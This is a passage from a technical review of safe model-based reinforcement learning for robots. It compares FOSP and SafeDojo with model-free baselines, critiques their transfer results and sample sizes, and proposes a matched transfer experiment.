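Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) transferred a model-based method, *FOSP*, which uses the same kind of world model as SafeDreamer but trains it first on recordings and then on the robot. The standard recordings contain 600 episodes, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy.

After this first phase, FOSP freezes the old policy and starts a new one. At each step both policies propose an action, and the critics score each action by its estimated return minus its estimated cost, each divided by the largest possible value. The action with the higher score is more likely to be chosen. With a temperature of 0.1, scores of 0.3 and 0.1 give the first action a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The old policy therefore keeps the robot fairly safe while the new one is still poor.

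Most of the paper's simulated experiments stay on the task the recordings came from. In one exception, Cao and colleagues trained on recordings of the Point robot's level 1 Goal task, then fine-tuned for 500,000 steps on level 2, which has more hazards, of more kinds. FOSP earned more reward at a lower safety cost than SafeDreamer trained the same way. Both methods use world models, so the test shows the value of FOSP's additions rather than the value of having a model. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appear elsewhere in the paper, but they were trained from scratch, without recordings.

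FOSP was also tested on a Franka robot arm that used a camera and the position of its gripper to reach a target while avoiding obstacles of unfamiliar shapes and sizes. On one task, collisions fell from 50% of trials before fine-tuning to 20% afterwards, and success rose from 40% to 65%. On another, collisions fell from 60% to 20%. These are large improvements from only 40 updates, but each figure comes from 20 trials, so a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. The arm also hit something in 40% of trials during fine-tuning, and no other method was tested on the arm for comparison.

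Another experiment by Cao and colleagues supports the worry about cost predictors. When the recordings contained too much safe data, the final policy earned high rewards but often violated the constraint. Too much unsafe data made the policy overly cautious. They attribute both problems to a model that predicts cost poorly when its data are unbalanced. A robot that was already safe in its old task would naturally produce recordings with too much safe data.

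### SafeDojo: the closest comparison so far

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Its world model is a video generator fine-tuned to predict what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. One round of training goes as follows:

1. From one starting image and instruction, the policy makes 16 attempts inside the video model, which predicts eight control steps at a time.
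2. One network rates each predicted frame for task success. Another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.
3. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief danger isn't lost in a long safe run.
4. The algorithm standardises rewards and costs within the group of 16, then subtracts the cost times a Lagrange multiplier from the reward.
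5. The policy update favours attempts with a high result. The cost limit for the multiplier is 0.2.

Standardising in step 4 also takes care of the scaling problem, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the standardised rewards unchanged.

The experiments compare SafeDojo with methods that started from the same trained network. Three of them help separate the effects of the world model and the constraint. PPO has neither, SafeVLA has a constraint but no world model, and WMPO trains in a world model with no constraint. All the methods trained with obstacles close to the object the arm had to pick up. The transfer test moved the obstacles farther from the object and into the arm's path, and the methods were not retrained. In the table, "safe success" means completing the task without a collision, and the collision-free rates are averages over the paper's 16 tasks.

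| Method | Familiar layouts: success, collision-free, safe success | New layouts: success, collision-free, safe success | Physical arm: success, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.1%, 61.4%, 39.9% | 52.1%, 70.4%, 43.3% | 36%, 14% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3%, 71.3%, 45.0% | 56.5%, 75.9%, 49.5% | 40%, 36% |
| WMPO | 60.6%, 64.4%, 44.9% | 55.8%, 68.3%, 46.1% | 52%, 18% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5%, 72.8%, 53.3% | 57.0%, 73.8%, 49.6% | 76%, 70% |

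On familiar layouts, SafeDojo achieved safe success more often than SafeVLA, mostly because it completed more tasks; the two avoided collisions about equally often. On new layouts, SafeDojo no longer had a lead. The per-task figures are consistent with 50 trials per task, or 800 in all, which would make the difference in safe success a single trial.

The constraint's effect carried over to new layouts better than the model's. There, adding the constraint raised the collision-free rate by 5.5 percentage points with or without a model, while adding a model lowered it by about 2 points with or without the constraint. The four methods also use different learning algorithms, which may account for some of these differences, but the results suggest that the constraint provided the safety and the model mainly improved task performance.

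The results on the physical arm fit the same interpretation. The tests covered five tasks with a box in the way, with ten trials of each. SafeDojo avoided contact in 35 of its 38 successes and SafeVLA in 18 of its 20, compared with 9 of 26 for WMPO and 7 of 18 for PPO. Both constrained methods were therefore safe in about nine out of ten successes, but SafeDojo, which has a model, succeeded almost twice as often as SafeVLA, which does not.

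That last gap is large, and it may reflect a practical strength of learned models. SafeDojo adapted to the real arm by mixing 50 collision-free demonstrations per task with its simulated data, so it needed no real collisions. *SafeDojo* does not explain how the model-free methods used those demonstrations, so part of the gap could come from the adaptation.

The comparison isn't fully matched in other ways. SafeDojo learned from 750 recorded collision episodes for each group of four tasks, while one SafeVLA policy had 4,282 collision episodes during training. This difference counts in favour of the model, but we don't know how SafeVLA would have performed with the same recordings. SafeDojo also trained a separate policy for every task, whereas SafeVLA seems to have had one per group. SafeDojo uses its video model only for training, so the new layouts tested whether the policy transfers, but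 not whether the model or its contact predictor still worked there.

### A matched transfer test

No study described here gives both kinds of method the same data and then transfers both. The test would not be hard to design. The Point robot's level 1 Goal task could be the source, with five target tasks that each change one thing:

| Change | Target task |
|---|---|
| Goal | Circle a fixed point among the same hazards |
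| Hazard layout | Reach goals among twice as many hazards |
| Robot body | Do the source task with the Car robot |
| Definition of a violation | Count a cost within 0.1 metres of a hazard as well as inside it |
| Stand-in for hardware | Do the source task with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction |

Both methods would use the policy update from SAC-Lagrangian, one on real steps and the other on runs generated by a learned model. They would start from the same million recorded steps, including violations, and have 500,000 steps on each target. All tuning would happen on the source task, as in the SQRL experiments, because tuning on the target would cause extra violations there. Each method would also learn every target from scratch, to measure the benefit of transfer.

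Further runs would reset one part at a time. If models transfer because the physics is shared, resetting the dynamics model should remove the advantage, and resetting only the cost predictor should leave most of it. Before any training on the target, researchers should also measure the share of real violations that the old cost predictor and the old cost critic miss. None of these studies reports this measurement, which would directly test the main objection to models.

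The main measure would be total cost on the target from the first step. Final return and the number of episodes needed to get within the cost limit would also be recorded. A limit of 25 would allow comparison with earlier work, and a second limit of 0.1 would make violations rare. Measuring a violation rate near 1% would take about 2,500 test episodes for each final policy. With ten seeds, the main comparison would require 400 runs, with a total of 200 million training steps and a billion evaluation steps. The simulation would take about 17 hours at 20,000 steps per second, the fastest speed Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium, but training the models would take much longer.

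Changing mass and friction doesn't test the effects of cameras, delays or worn joints, so the last step would still be a test on a physical robot. Distinguishing a 10% collision rate from a 20% one by two standard errors takes about 100 trials per method, but SafeDojo's tests on the arm had 50.
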